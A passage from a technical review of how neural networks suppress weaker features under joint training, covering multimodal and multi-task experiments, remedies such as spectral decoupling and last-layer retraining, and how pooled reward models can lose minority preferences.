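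The choice of comparison pictures also affects which features a network suppresses. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) gives a theorem about batches in which every candidate shares certain features with the correct partner. Under the theorem's conditions, any network with the lowest possible loss suppresses those features. For example, if all the candidates are red, redness cannot help the network find the partner. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes one remedy that draws the comparison pictures from the same cluster as the original. By the theorem's logic, this should weaken the feature that defines the cluster and leave more error for other features to reduce, but it could also suppress a defining feature that someone later needs.

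*Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) used the joined pictures of digits and vehicles described earlier, and scrambled one half at a time to test which half a network had learned. Its results suggest that an extra training signal from the vehicle half alone also helped the network learn the harder, more complex features.

Recent work on contrastive learning also has a definition of suppression that depends on how easily a later classifier can read the feature. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, measure the smallest average squared error that a linear readout can achieve:

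e = min over a of E[(h − aᵀf)²]

Here h is the value of the feature and f is the representation, both centred on zero. The network counts as suppressing a feature if e is above zero for any feature on a list drawn up in advance. The unit from the previous section that output 2y₁ + y₂ would count as suppressing y₂, because the best linear readout of y₂ has an error of 0.8, where guessing zero every time gives 1. This definition is useful when the later classifier will be simple, but like the earlier ones, it does not require another feature to have caused the error.

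Wu and colleagues' remedy rewards a network for placing different pictures far apart relative to the distance between two views of the same picture. It outperformed the standard contrastive method on simulated data they designed to cause suppression and on a leukaemia dataset.

### A separate output for each feature

In the experiments above, features compete to predict a single target. Lampinen and colleagues removed this competition by giving each feature its own output. Their odd-or-even network, described in the opening section, had four hidden layers and learned from 4,096 strings. The researchers usually repeated the easy bit in four places. The hard feature, the parity of four other bits, is difficult because any three of those bits alone give no information about the answer, so learning part of the rule doesn't improve the network's predictions.

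The network learned the easy feature almost immediately. Even before training, a linear classifier could decode it from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The hard feature took much longer to learn. The roughly tenfold gap in variance explained between the two features remained after the network output both with perfect accuracy.

The easy feature's contribution to the network's activity kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, and grew especially fast while accuracy on the hard feature was improving. In the one network that the researchers examined unit by unit, the units that ended up carrying the most information about the hard feature had at first carried the most about the easy one. In these units, responses to both features grew together.

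Much of this activity may have no effect on the answers. The last hidden layer had 64 units, but the two outputs depended on only two directions of its activity. As Lampinen and colleagues point out in their 2025 follow-up, changes in any other direction do not affect the outputs. A feature's large share of the representation can therefore overstate how much it contributes to the answers.

### Training order and frequency

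The easy feature might dominate because the network learns it first, or because it is simpler. To separate these explanations, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard feature began with the larger share, but the easy one soon overtook it. The final gap was smaller than with simultaneous training, so learning order explains part of the easy feature's dominance.

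The rest seems to come from the several routes to parity mentioned earlier. To account for these routes, the researchers measured how much variance all 16 possible patterns of the four bits explained together. A large gap remained when they trained both features simultaneously. It closed only when they combined this measure with training the hard feature first.

This second measure, however, is biased toward the hard feature. Even in an untrained network, the 16 patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did, so some of the activity attributed to the hard feature may be carried over from the input and play no part in computing parity.

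In another experiment, each network learned two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind appeared in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features in effect receive more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier.

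Part of the difference follows from the measure itself. A feature that is present with frequency p and moves the activity by a distance d adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. That is 0.25d² for the common feature and 0.09d² for the rare one, so even if the network responded to both equally strongly, the common feature would explain 2.8 times as much variance. The experiment's finding that rare features explain less variance therefore does not by itself prove that the network encodes them more weakly.

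It also differs from the minority task in the previous section, which had labels for only a tenth of the examples and therefore less weight in the loss. Here every example had a label for the rare feature, though the label was usually "absent".

### Transformers and exceptions

The gap between easy and hard features was larger in deeper networks and in those that started with smaller weights, as the theory of deep linear networks suggests. Layer width made little difference, which is evidence that a shortage of units did not cause the gap.

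Lampinen and colleagues then trained transformers with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that produces the answers one at a time. The inputs were strings of letters, and each network was trained to produce eight features, ranging from the presence of an exact sequence to the parity of several matches. Just before the output, simple features generally explained more variance than complex ones, and features produced earlier explained more than later ones. In the encoder, no feature explained much of the variance, but features that involved more letters tended to explain more.

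With strings of nested brackets, the type of the first bracket, a simple feature, dominated near the transformer's output, while the maximum depth of nesting dominated in the encoder. With English-like sentences, the identity of a noun explained far more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural, because identity has more possible answers.

The preference for shape mentioned earlier is another exception. ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers, favoured shape even though they learned colour first. Convolutional networks without such connections favoured colour. ResNets also favoured colour and texture when the researchers added two more objects to each picture and reduced the possible answers for each feature to two.

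Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could also reverse the preference. In the networks trained on strings of zeros and ones, moderate dropout combined with Adam, a common optimiser, gave the hard feature a slightly larger share than the easy one, but only at the very end of training. The easy feature still dominated when accuracy on the hard feature was between 90% and 95%. With ordinary gradient descent, the easy feature stayed ahead throughout.

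### Why joint networks look like easy-only networks

In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen compared networks trained on both an easy and a hard task with networks trained on only one of them. They measured the distance between each network's representations of every pair of inputs, then correlated these distances between networks. By this measure, the networks trained on both tasks closely resembled those trained on only the easy task.

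The measure gives most weight to whatever changes the activity most, so this does not necessarily mean that joint training had erased the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard task did not closely resemble one another either. Hermann and Lampinen give a small example with two hidden units and the rule "exactly one of two inputs is 1". One network can use one unit for "at least one" and the other for "both", while a second network uses a unit for each of the two valid combinations. Both networks always answer correctly, but the correlation between their distances is −0.8.

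*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves a general version of this point for linear networks with one hidden layer. Any invertible change to the hidden activity leaves the network's answers unchanged if the output weights undo it. Suppose two hidden units each carry one feature and have equal variance. Dividing the second unit's activity by 4.4 and multiplying its output weights by 4.4 reduces its share of the variance from 50% to about 5% without changing any answer.

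Accuracy therefore does not determine a feature's share, but training can still favour some shares over others. If the weights are as small as possible and the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Braun and colleagues' formulas imply that each direction's share is proportional to its strength. Directions with strengths 4 and 1 would take 80% and 20%. Braun and colleagues also show that a network that must tolerate random changes to its weights has much less freedom in how it represents the task.

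A small share causes practical problems. In the rescaled example, noise in the second unit reaches the output 4.4 times as strongly. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, much smaller changes to the hidden activity could flip the answer about the hard feature. The hard feature was also harder to find when there were more easy ones. It appeared in the third-strongest direction of activity with one easy feature, and in the fifth or sixth with three or four.

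### How far separate labels protect the hard feature

Networks usually predicted the hard feature accurately when it had its own label, but it seldom took up an equal share of the representation. Accuracy fell most clearly in the four-feature experiment, where the researchers drew each network's features at random from five levels of difficulty.

Accuracy on the hardest feature was highest when its companions were easy, but it should have been lowest if easy features were enough to suppress it. Accuracy was lower with harder companions, perhaps because they too needed many examples and the dataset was small. The researchers did not compare these results with networks trained on the hardest feature alone, so easy companions may still have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

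These experiments provide little evidence about how often accuracy would suffer in practice, because their conditions favoured the hard feature. The features were independent, every example had a correct label for each one, and most experiments had enough examples for the network to learn them all. Some networks went through their training data hundreds of thousands of times. The networks were small and learned only a handful of features, so the results don't show what happens when thousands of features share a trunk.

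*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), which shares two authors with the planted-feature experiments, reported broadly compatible results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. Simple features dominated early in training, while complex ones emerged gradually and tended to matter less to the network's decisions. Because these features were not planted, their order of appearance cannot show whether the simple ones suppressed the complex ones.

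## Real data: which inputs lose out, and what brings them back

Suppression is harder to establish in real data than in the planted experiments. Networks that combine two types of input, such as pictures and text, make it easier to establish, because researchers can train the same network on one input alone for comparison. These networks usually predict a single label from both inputs, so gradient starvation can occur.

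### One input crowds out another

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify items from a picture and a text. Each input had its own encoder, and a classifier combined the encoders' outputs. The joint network did worse than the better of two networks trained on one input each. The researchers then froze the jointly trained encoders and tested each separately with a new classifier. The image encoder's accuracy was zero on some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", although a network trained only on images had recognised some of those items. The text encoder failed on other classes.

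This is good evidence of suppression in the causal sense, because the comparison includes a network trained on images alone. But zero accuracy on a class doesn't prove that the encoder carried no information about it, because a classifier choosing among many classes can miss one whose signal is weak.

Huang, Lin and colleagues also proved, for simplified data, that a joint network learns only some of its inputs well, and that the random starting weights help determine which. An input can therefore lose out without being harder to learn. Their network uses a smoothed ReLU, whose output near zero is proportional to x^q, with q at least 3. When q is 3, a small weight w grows at a rate proportional to w², so early advantages increase rapidly. If two weights start at 0.011 and 0.010 under otherwise identical conditions, the first reaches 1 when the second is only at 0.1. In the two-layer linear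 networks described earlier, two equally strong features that started 10% apart would stay 10% apart as they grew.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured how much each input contributes. Their network had one branch per input, each with its own output for the same label, and modules that passed information between the branches. They cut this exchange by replacing what each branch received with its average over the training data. For a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements, they calculated

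u(depth | colour) = (A − A′)/A

where A is the accuracy of the colour branch with information from the depth branch and A′ is its accuracy without it. This "conditional utilization rate" was 0.63 for depth, given colour, but only 0.01 for colour, given depth. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that such networks are greedy: they come to rely on the input they learn from fastest and stop learning from the other.

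Giving each branch its own loss did not prevent the imbalance, because the depth input could also reduce the colour branch's error through the connecting modules. An extra output protects a slow input only if the fast input can't reach that output.

The two rates alone don't prove suppression, because colour might add nothing that depth lacks, or might predict gestures poorly even in a network trained on colour alone. So the researchers also estimated how fast the network was learning from each input, using the size of the gradients relative to the weights, and steered training towards the neglected one. This made the network's use of its inputs more balanced and improved accuracy on new examples in three datasets, including the gesture dataset.

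One input can also dominate in much larger models. *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n on 7,442 clips of actors expressing six emotions. When the models received both face and voice, their errors resembled those they made from the face alone. With only the voice, Gemma 3n strongly tended to answer "neutral" when it was wrong, but this tendency almost disappeared when it also received the face. Kim and colleagues examined models that were already trained, so their results don't show whether training on faces had stopped the models from learning about voices. The face may just have been more informative.

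### Adding images late

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, tested one possible cause by varying when image training began. The researchers first trained language models on between 0 and 800 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. They then trained each model on another 200 billion tokens, half text and half image data. The image task was to write captions in some runs and to generate pictures in others. The layers that processed only images started from random weights in every run.

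The longer a model had trained on text alone, the weaker the activity in its image layers and the less it attended to image tokens. The researchers call this "vision laziness". Every model in this comparison received the same amount of image data, so a shortage of it can't explain the effect.

The evidence about performance is harder to interpret. In a separate experiment, models that began image training later did worse on most visual tests, but they also saw less image data because the total was fixed at one trillion tokens. A model that started on images after 800 billion tokens saw only a fifth as much image data as one that started immediately.

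Gradient starvation could explain the result for captions. A good language model can predict many words of a caption from the words before them, which leaves less error for the image to reduce. Gradient starvation explains image generation less well, because image activity fell there too, even though text training doesn't supply the visual details. Low activity and attention don't prove that a model ignores an image, just as a small share of variance didn't mean that the odd-or-even network ignored its hard feature. The internal measurements fit a network that uses a feature but devotes little activity to it, though the lower test scores suggest that something else may also have gone wrong.

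### A head that uses another task's feature

When tasks have separate labels, joint training can also harm a task by giving its head access to a feature it shouldn't use. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, studied tasks whose labels are correlated in training but not in the same way afterwards. Suppose labels a and b are each +1 or −1 and agree with probability m. Each has its own feature, x_a or x_b, with variance 1 and a mean of μ times its label. The best estimate of the log-odds that a is +1 is then

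2μx_a + ln[(m·e^(μx_b) + (1−m)·e^(−μx_b)) / ((1−m)·e^(μx_b) + m·e^(−μx_b))]

If the labels are independent (m = 0.5), the second term is zero and only x_a matters. If they agree 90% of the time, the second term can add or subtract up to 2.2, so the best head for task a also uses x_b. Using x_b improves predictions in training but makes them worse if the labels later stop agreeing.

A network trained only on task a is less likely to represent x_b. In a joint network, the trunk must represent x_b for the other task, so both heads can readily use it. Hu and colleagues also point out that when data are limited, a head will give such a feature some weight by chance, even if the labels are independent.

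The experiments used synthetic data and pictures that each contained two handwritten digits. They measured misuse as the share of the output's gradient that came from features irrelevant to the task.

| | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Share from irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one task | 98.1% | 87.4% | 26% |
| Digits, joint | 98.7% | 84.6% | 33% |
| Synthetic, one task | 93.1% | 90.6% | 13% |
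| Synthetic, joint | 93.6% | 88.2% | 25% |

Joint training reduced validation accuracy in both cases, but training accuracy rose slightly. The heads had gained an unhelpful feature, and these results don't indicate that the trunk had lost a useful one. A drop in accuracy below a single-task baseline is negative transfer, but it doesn't prove suppression.

Poor tuning can also cause a drop. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) simulated searches that tried only three learning rates. The standard deviation of the results across different choices of rates was six to seven times that across random seeds at one setting. A joint network may therefore look worse than the baseline only because its learning rate is less well tuned. To establish suppression, researchers also need to check whether the trunk carries the feature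 and whether the feature recovers when they weaken its competitor.

### Slowing the faster input

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made that second check in *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, using the same collection of emotion clips as Kim and colleagues. Sound dominated video in their small network, whereas Kim and colleagues saw video dominate sound in the large models. So the dominant input depends on the network and its training as well as on the clips.

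While the sound encoder was learning fastest, they added a penalty to the loss:

(α/2)‖w − w_prev‖²

Here w lists the current weights of the sound encoder and w_prev lists its weights at the end of the previous pass through the data. The penalty makes these weights move more slowly, and α increases with the lead that sound has over video. It leaves the video encoder alone. The researchers also tried giving each input its own loss, with these accuracies:

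| Training method | Both inputs | Sound | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 66.6% | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| Sound slowed early | 71.9% | 60.0% | 49.7% |
| Separate loss for each input | 70.8% | 60.5% | 55.2% |
| Separate losses and sound slowed | 75.7% | 61.6% | 61.2% |

Video accuracy improved when the researchers held sound back, direct evidence that fast learning from sound had suppressed learning from video. Doubling the length of ordinary training raised video accuracy only from 35.1% to 35.4%, so the network did not simply need more time to learn from video. Sound accuracy did not fall, so the network evidently had the capacity to learn from both.

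Separate losses helped video even more than slowing the training on sound did, as the one-label theory predicts. Both methods seem to fix the first outcome, in which a network never learns a feature properly. But it is also possible that the encoder had learned the feature and the original classifier did not use it. Ruling this out would require training a new classifier on the frozen video encoder.

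The paper also reports that the video encoder "acquired" less information during ordinary training. This is weaker evidence because the paper measures information by the average squared gradient, which would shrink whenever sound had already removed the error. Reporting a smaller gradient is therefore mostly another way of describing the mechanism.

### Penalising large outputs

Spectral decoupling, the remedy from *Gradient Starvation*, doesn't require knowing which feature is easy. It removes weight decay and instead penalises the squares of the network's outputs. Let m_i = y_iŷ_i be the margin of training example i. Since y_i² = 1, the squared margin equals the squared output, and the loss becomes

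Σ log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (c/2) Σ m_i²

The slope of this loss with respect to m_i is −ε_i + c·m_i, where ε_i = 1/(1 + e^(m_i)) is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. If the network is flexible enough to set each training output separately, every slope is zero at the end of training:

m_i = ε_i/c

This equation is the same for every example, so all of them end with the same margin m. The response to feature j is then m·Σ_i u_ij, where u_ij is the amount of feature j in example i. The response no longer depends on the strengths of the features, so making one feature stronger doesn't reduce the response to another.

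In the earlier two-example case with weight decay, raising the strong feature's strength from 2 to 6 increased the ratio of the two responses from 7:1 to about 23:1. With spectral decoupling, the ratio stays at 7:1. Whether the penalty also makes the weak response larger depends on c. The weak response is 0.08 when c is 1 and 0.33 when c is 0.1.

Spectral decoupling doesn't help with the features 4y and y, which form a single direction under this definition. Lim and colleagues showed that it can't remove a preference that also appears under squared error.

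*Gradient Starvation* tested spectral decoupling on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was below 5, but a quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits.

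The network had still learned colour. When the researchers showed it coloured pictures with no digit, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as with ordinary training. But it was not completely confident in its colour-based answers, as the ordinary network was, so shape could override colour when both were present.

This demonstrates control more than it fairly tests suppression. The researchers used the test pictures to choose the strength of the penalty, which they acknowledge isn't normally possible. Colour was also more predictive than shape in training, at about 85% on average against 75%, so some preference for it was justified.

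In one test, networks had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the method pulled the outputs towards a target value and had four settings, two for each hair colour. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the network more likely to output "blond", rather than from changing the features it learned.

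In theory, spectral decoupling fixes the first outcome by preserving the error that a network needs to learn a weak feature. These tests recorded only the networks' answers, so they can't show whether a network learned a new feature or its output made more use of one that the trunk already carried.

### Erasing the easy feature

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, tried to remove easy features during training. They attached a small auxiliary network to an early or middle layer and trained it to predict the label from that layer's activity. Its gradients did not reach the main network, so it could only use features already present in that layer.

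At regular intervals, they froze the auxiliary network and adjusted the main network's layers below it until the auxiliary network gave every label the same probability. This erased whatever the auxiliary network had been using, so the upper layers had to use something else. The depth at which they attached the auxiliary network controlled how complex a feature it could find.

Their most informative test used the joined pictures of digits and vehicles described earlier. After ordinary training, a simple classifier could partly decode the vehicle from early layers, but less well from later ones. The sieve made the digit harder to decode and the vehicle easier to decode in the later layers.

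The effect on the network's answers was much less impressive. When the researchers scrambled the vehicles, so that only the digits gave the answer, accuracy fell from 100% after ordinary training to 48.9% with the sieve, close to the 50% expected by chance. When they scrambled the digits instead, accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%. The sieve removed the network's reliance on digits, but the network learned to use vehicles only slightly better. The method worked far better on coloured digits, where accuracy from shape alone rose from 57.0% to 99.5%.

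So weakening the easy feature is not always enough. The vehicles may have been too hard to learn under these training conditions, or the repeated erasing may have disrupted learning in general.

The sieve also did well on ordinary photographs. In one dataset of human activities, every training picture had a typical background, such as rocks for climbing, and the test pictures had unusual ones. Without using any test pictures for tuning, the sieve reached 65.8% accuracy, against 35.3% for ordinary training. But another network trained in the ordinary way reached 60.9% when it started from self-supervised weights. Tiwari and Shenoy's own network had already been trained on ImageNet, so the starting weights may account for much of the gain.

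On the celebrity photographs, the sieve made hair colour easier to decode and gender harder, especially in the upper layers. This is more direct evidence that the sieve changed the trunk. When the sieve works, it can repair the first outcome or recover a feature that the network has in its early layers but loses later.

### Retraining only the last layer

Bringing back a feature that the trunk already represents doesn't require changing the trunk. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks normally, then froze everything before the last layer and trained a new last layer on a small balanced dataset. In the bird photographs, for example, this dataset had equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on each type of background.

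The tests used four tasks, each with an easy but unreliable clue. The clue was the background when classifying birds, gender when classifying celebrities' hair colour, negation words when judging whether two sentences contradict each other, and mentions of particular groups of people when detecting toxic online comments. "Worst group" means the combination of label and clue on which the network did worst.

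| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The results were close to those of Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. Most of the failures on rare groups therefore came from how the last layer weighted its inputs. This is the third outcome, in which the trunk carries a feature that the head doesn't use properly.

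Another experiment with birds supports this. When every training picture had a matching background, accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. On pictures with a plain grey background, the same network reached 94%, almost matching a network trained without informative backgrounds. However, these networks had previously trained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognise birds there.

To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on joined pictures with a digit in the top half and a harder image below. Even when the digit always matched the label and the network got every conflicting picture in its worst group wrong, they could accurately decode a second digit or a piece of clothing from the trunk. They could do this for vehicles only if the digit sometimes didn't match the label. Exceptions in 1% of the pictures were enough to bring accuracy close to that of a network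 trained on vehicles alone. The exceptions matter because the network can't get them right using the digit, so it can still reduce its error by learning the other feature. Tiwari and Shenoy's test had no exceptions, which may be why vehicles recovered so poorly.

Retraining only the last layer has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures. When shape and texture disagreed, the network followed shape 34.0% of the time, up from 21.4%. Training a whole network on the altered pictures gave 81.4%. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. Retraining a classifier on features from all the layers improved accuracy on the worst group in several standard tests.

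In a multi-task network, each head learns from its own task's labels, so retraining it on the same data would change little. If a head has picked up another task's feature, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, retraining it on new data in which the tasks' labels are not correlated could help. Retraining the head could not restore a feature that the trunk never learned.

### Balancing the tasks

Most remedies designed for multi-task networks change how the tasks' gradients combine in the trunk. If the gradients g₁ and g₂ of two tasks conflict, meaning that g₁·g₂ is negative, PCGrad replaces g₁ with

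g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²)g₂

and treats g₂ in the same way. MGDA looks for a step that lowers every task's loss at once, and IMTL looks for one that makes the same angle with every task's gradient. GradNorm, introduced earlier, only adjusts the loss weights.

In the earlier linear example with a single shared unit, the two tasks' errors were sin²θ and cos²θ. These always add up to 1, so turning the unit towards one feature helps one task as much as it harms the other. If the heads always adapt to the unit, the two gradients point in opposite directions. PCGrad cancels both, and MGDA finds no step that helps both tasks, so the unit stays at its random starting angle and each task is usually left partly learned. An unequally weighted sum of the losses would give the whole unit to one task. Neither approach lowers the total error; that would take a second unit.

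The example also shows that a weighted sum can miss some compromises between tasks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studies this failure in general and links it to "gradient disagreement". It also notes that a well-tuned weighted sum has matched or beaten the specialised methods in experiments.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared specialised multi-task methods with the plain sum of the losses, giving all of them standard protections against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum, either on labelled data or in reinforcement learning. Their analysis suggests that many of the specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which other techniques can do with less computation.

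Xin and colleagues tested whether PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and IMTL could improve on the best trade-off available from fixed task weights. They trained networks to translate English into French and Chinese, varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, and plotted the losses for the two languages. All four methods ended on the same curve as the fixed weights. In most runs, the task weights the methods chose barely changed during training.

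Balancing worked less well for two languages with very different amounts of data, 41 million examples for French and 610,000 for Romanian. On new text, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 were best for both languages. The specialised methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did clearly worse. Xin and colleagues attribute this mainly to how strongly training protects against overfitting on the smaller dataset. Equal weights removed the imbalance in the earlier calculations, which assumed unlimited data, but they are not always best for a task with few examples.

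Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. When Xin and colleagues used that time to train a deeper network instead, performance on both languages improved. The larger network shifted the whole trade-off curve between the languages, which changing the fixed task weights cannot do.

Some studies report gains from balancing. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, PCGrad improved on plain joint training by an average of 3.5% across five datasets, but they did not compare it with a tuned weighted sum. In Khan's adapter experiment, GradNorm did almost as well as PCGrad, so better weights might have been enough there too.

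*Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) supports that interpretation. It sets each task's weight in inverse proportion to the size of its gradient. On indoor scenes with four tasks, including depth estimation and edge detection, the average weights closely matched those from an exhaustive search. Balancing methods may therefore be most useful as a quick way to find good weights.

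Better loss weights can fix the first outcome when a network neglects a feature because the task that uses it counts for too little in the loss. None of these comparisons measured which features the trunks encoded, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that a suppressed feature had returned.

Changing which layers the tasks share can also reduce competition. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared models that used the same weights for text and images with models that had separate feed-forward layers for each. Feed-forward layers are the parts of a transformer that process each token individually. Models that shared all their weights predicted both text and images worse than models trained on either alone. Using separate feed-forward layers while still sharing attention made both predictions better than training alone did. The separate layers also added weights, so some of the improvement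 may come from greater capacity.

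## How a reward model can lose a minority preference

A reward model with one score learns from one kind of label, so the features of a reply can compete to predict that label, as in gradient starvation. A reward model with several scores has several heads on a shared trunk, and a narrow layer or a small loss weight can leave one head without the feature it needs. Even if the trunk represents every relevant feature, either kind of model can still lose a minority preference because of how it combines people's judgements.

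### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most preference data consist of comparisons, in which a rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these choices into scores. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), with g = r(A) − r(B)

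Training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−g)), the cross-entropy loss from the earlier sections, but g is now the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one instead of the margin. Developers usually start from a language model that already follows instructions. They replace its output layer with a head that computes one number from the activity at the last token of the reply, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes.

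### Four designs

The simplest design is the pooled reward model, which has one head and learns from everyone's comparisons together.

Other reward models score several qualities, such as correctness and safety, and train the trunk and all the heads at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, add a pooled score to such a model and minimise

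−E[log σ(w·(f_chosen − f_rejected))] + E‖Vf − ratings‖²

where f is the trunk's output for a reply, w is the head for the pooled score and V holds the heads for the separate qualities. Detailed ratings are much scarcer than comparisons, but each term is an average over its own dataset, so scarcity alone doesn't reduce the weight of the ratings. *Pragma-VL* (2026) describes a variant in which heads for helpfulness and harmlessness train together with the trunk. The researchers then freeze all of these and train a final head to combine the two scores.

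In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) kept the trunk of their model, ArmoRM, frozen throughout. They stored the trunk's output for each reply and used linear regression to predict 19 scores from it. They then subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, so that the results no longer correlated with verbosity. A small gating network uses the prompt to set a weight for each score, and the final score is the weighted sum.

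The remaining design gives each group of people its own score, as in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) go further and give each rater separate weights on features that the model learns from all raters jointly. For a new person, they freeze the features and fit only that person's weights.

### Objectives and groups of people

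An objective, such as safety, is a standard for judging replies, while a group is a set of people who may disagree with others about any objective. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats both as "hidden context", information that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half of the comparisons record which reply was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. A reward model trained on all of them has no input indicating which question the rater was answering.

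Separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness remove that ambiguity, but each head still averages over raters. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators often disagree about safety refusals and about how long a reply should be. A model can therefore have a separate safety score that doesn't reflect the views of people who think chatbots refuse too often. ArmoRM's gate doesn't help them, because its only input is the prompt, so everyone who sends the same prompt gets the same weights. ArmoRM's verbosity correction is sensible if the preference for length is a bias in the ratings, but it also discounts the preferences of people who really want long replies.

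### A minority that loses with every feature intact

Suppose 90% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. The average loss is

0.9·log(1 + e^(−g)) + 0.1·log(1 + e^g)

The slope of the loss is σ(g) − 0.9, where g is the reward gap between A and B, so the loss is lowest when g = ln 9, or about 2.2. The pooled model then predicts the split among raters exactly, and its trunk may carry every feature that either side uses. But a system that maximises the score always picks A, so the 10% of raters who prefer B never get it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the minority also loses out completely when raters split 51% to 49%, although the gap is then only 0.04.

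Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving the chatbot away from its starting point. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the chatbot's odds of giving A instead of B are its starting odds multiplied by e^(g/β). If the starting odds are even and β is 1, the odds become 9 to 1, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, they become about 3.5 billion to 1. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case "preference collapse". A chatbot that already favoured A by 9 to 1 would end at 81 to 1 even with β = 1, and Xiao and colleagues found that the starting odds between two sampled replies from Llama-2-7B, a language model, were often very lopsided. A chatbot's neglect of a minority therefore doesn't prove that its reward model lost the preference.

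Matching the raters' split is not clearly better than always picking A. If the chatbot gives A nine times in ten whoever is asking, people get their preferred reply 82% of the time on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 90% if it always gives A. Satisfying everyone requires information about who is asking, which is Barreto and colleagues' main argument for personal scores.

### Pooling as a Borda count

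Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled model ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that can differ from majority rule when there are more than two replies. A reply's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another reply, averaged over all the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a network that can give any reply any score.

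A minority can win under this rule. Suppose there are eleven replies, and 90% of raters rank A first and B second, while the other 10% rank B first and A last. A wins 90% of its comparisons, but B wins 91%, because the majority prefers B to nine of the ten other replies (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and the minority prefers it to all ten (0.1 × 1 = 0.1). The pooled model therefore ranks B above A, although nine in ten raters prefer A.

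Comparisons don't record how much a choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses one unit of benefit when the chatbot includes the information, while each of the other 20% gains ten. Including it helps by 1.2 units on average, but a pooled model would learn to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A wider trunk wouldn't help, because the labels don't show how strong each preference is. Numerical ratings can show this, and regression on them learns the average rating.

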